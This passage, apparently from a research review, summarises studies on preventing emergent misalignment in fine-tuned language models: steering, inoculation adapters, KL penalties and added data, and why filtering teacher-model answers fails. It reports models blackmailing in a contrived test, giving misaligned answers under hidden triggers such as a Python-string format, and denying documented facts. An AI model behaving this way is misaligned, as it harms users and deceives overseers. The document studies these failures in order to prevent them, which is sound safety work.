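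Steering was less selective for medical advice. It reduced general misalignment from 19.8 to 0.2 per cent, but also cut harmful medical answers from 52 to 30 per cent. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66 to 91 per cent without steering, but scored 66 or 38 per cent with it, depending on the steering strength. This may be because a model that learns from its own attempts needs to make good ones, and strong steering towards "evil" can make those less likely.

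Inoculation adapters apply the same idea to the weights. Riché and colleagues first trained a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone. They then froze it and kept it attached while a second adapter learned the actual task, and discarded it afterwards. In one setup, the task data contained only enciphered French, and the wanted trait was French. The model learned some plain French without reliably learning the cipher, although this training included no unencoded French words.

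A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size did not suppress the unwanted trait, so merely disturbing the model during training is not enough. An adapter for an unrelated trait suppressed it somewhat, but much less than the correct adapter did. This partial effect may arise because the model associates what it learns with whatever is present during training, as Riché and Warncke proposed for prompts.

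Discarding the adapter also removes one possible trigger. In three setups where inoculation prompting left triggers, the researchers found none with the basic version of the adapter, and an automated search found no prompts that made the models significantly more misaligned than before training. Versions that kept more of the wanted trait left more triggers. The average advantage of adapters over the best other methods is uncertain, because results varied widely between setups.

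### Ordinary data and penalties on change

A developer can also limit spillover with a penalty on changes to the model's answers:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{examples}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_x(\theta, \theta_0)\big]$$

where $D_x$ is the KL divergence, as in reinforcement learning, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The choice of prompts matters. At the training prompts, the penalty resists the lesson itself. At unrelated prompts, it resists change there but does not limit what happens on prompts outside the set.

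Kaczér and colleagues used the training prompts. They also tried mixing in ordinary examples, equal to 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data. They chose these either at random or by how much worse a group of misaligned models predicted the answer than the aligned model did:

$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents examples with a very low loss from dominating. The researchers left out refusals, which otherwise filled the top of the ranking and made answers less coherent. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on bad medical advice.

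| Method | Harmful answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51.7% | 19.8% |
| Penalty at the training prompts | 35.8% | 1.6% |
| Random ordinary examples | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| Selected ordinary examples | 52.4% | 1.5% |

Training on the selected examples removed most of the general misalignment and left the narrow lesson intact. Misaligned models predicted these examples badly, so becoming broadly misaligned would have raised the loss on them. None of the misaligned models used to select the examples had trained on medical advice, so what made the examples useful was not specific to that subject.

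The penalty prevented some harmless learning too. In one task, the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators such as plus and minus. Ordinary training reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the three difficult versions, while training with the penalty stayed at 0 or 1 per cent. However, the penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, so the operator task may exaggerate how much the penalty hinders learning. Of the existing methods Riché and colleagues compared, a penalty at neutral prompts gave the worst overall balance between wanted and unwanted traits. The wanted traits they chose were also meant to generalise, but the penalty applies to any change at those prompts, whether wanted or not.

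The main weakness of adding data is that the new examples may not cover the prompts where the problem remains. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers replaced "road trip" with "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

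Adding ordinary chat data to the training reduced misalignment on prompts that resembled the added data, but left much of it on prompts that resembled the insecure code. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions was below 0.4 per cent, but it rose to 22.3 per cent when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Training on 10,000 chat examples after the insecure code worked better, but the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the Python format, about ten times the rate without it.

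### Why filtering can fail

In June 2026, Engels and Nanda tested whether deleting bad examples from the training data removes the bad trait they seem to teach, in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, disbelief that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They fine-tuned the pre-trained version of the model on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 training data, keeping the prompts the same but using answers from different teacher models.

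Models fine-tuned on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro showed blackmail and date confusion, but those fine-tuned on the original Olmo answers did not. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave results like those of the Olmo data, so Gemini's answers largely caused these two traits. Distress hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, but it fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's.

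Engels and Nanda then looked for the prompts responsible. About 5 per cent of the prompts involved roleplay. The blackmail disappeared when they used Olmo's answers for these prompts and kept Gemini's for the rest, but it remained when they deleted the prompts instead. Date confusion followed the same pattern for the 7 per cent of prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Gemini's answers to either group of prompts were also enough to produce the corresponding trait when all the other answers came from Olmo's data.

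The researchers had started with seven possible reasons why filtering fails, and the experiments weakened some of them.

| Possible reason | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild versions of the trait escape the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning carries the trait in unrelated data | Less likely, since teacher and student had different starting weights |
| The data point to a Gemini persona learned in pre-training | Unlikely in its simplest form, since the three traits behaved differently |
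| The data suggest an assistant that would also have this trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so pre-training decides it | Possible for distress, but not the main cause of the other two |
| The choice of prompts itself produces the trait | Possible for distress, but not the main cause of the other two |
| Pre-training fixes the trait whatever the fine-tuning data | Ruled out for blackmail and date confusion |

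Tang and colleagues found some transfer even between different model families, which weakens the evidence against subliminal learning. Small amounts of data could also have large effects. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts, less than 1 per cent of the total, increased blackmail. These prompts came from a safety dataset, and Gemini or Olmo had refused each one.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced the main result with models that anyone can download. Gemma 4, which almost always blackmails in the test, wrote answers to 20,000 prompts for a Nemotron model that rarely blackmailed.

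| Training data for the Nemotron model | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Roleplay prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

The same training did not transfer blackmailing behaviour to a smaller pre-trained Qwen model, so the effect depends on the student model as well as the data.

In another experiment by Conmy, a Qwen model became more prone to expressing distress after training on Gemma's answers. Deleting every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the model from identifying as Gemma but did not reduce the distress. This is evidence against the idea that the model was copying a persona it knew by name. Doubling the number of answers deleted for negative emotion also barely reduced the distress.

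In the second experiment, on censorship, a small Llama model trained on Qwen's answers denied about 35 per cent of documented facts critical of China, compared with 1 per cent before training. This happened even though a filter had removed the answers it flagged as sensitive, which numbered only four in 20,000. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers cut the rate to about 5 per cent. Training on better answers directly favours the intended behaviour on a subject, which deleting examples does not do.

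### Several routes or a simpler story about data

A learner with one flexible mechanism could produce the filtering results without rival routes. It could carry a trait over from similar answers and lose it when better answers filled the gap in the training data. One mechanism can also explain the results with the fish recipes and the Python format, because the training data linked bad behaviour to those features. It can explain the effect of the repeated clean examples too, since they showed the model directly how to behave without the instruction.

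The interventions on activations are better evidence for the account. With steering, the model trained on the same insecure-code examples and learned them about equally well, yet the misalignment almost disappeared. The data alone cannot explain that difference. The steering direction came from the model before fine-tuning, so part of the misalignment apparently depended on strengthening something the model already had. The "Bob" experiment supports a similar conclusion for prompts, because the same sentence had different effects depending on what the model had learned to associate with it. Inoculation adapters support this point less, since the researchers built the unwanted computation themselves.

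None of these experiments traced two complete solutions in the model and showed that training switched it from one to the other. Their results also fit a single computation that combines general and task-specific features in different proportions. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to identify the candidate circuits before fine-tuning and correctly predict which one an intervention will strengthen.
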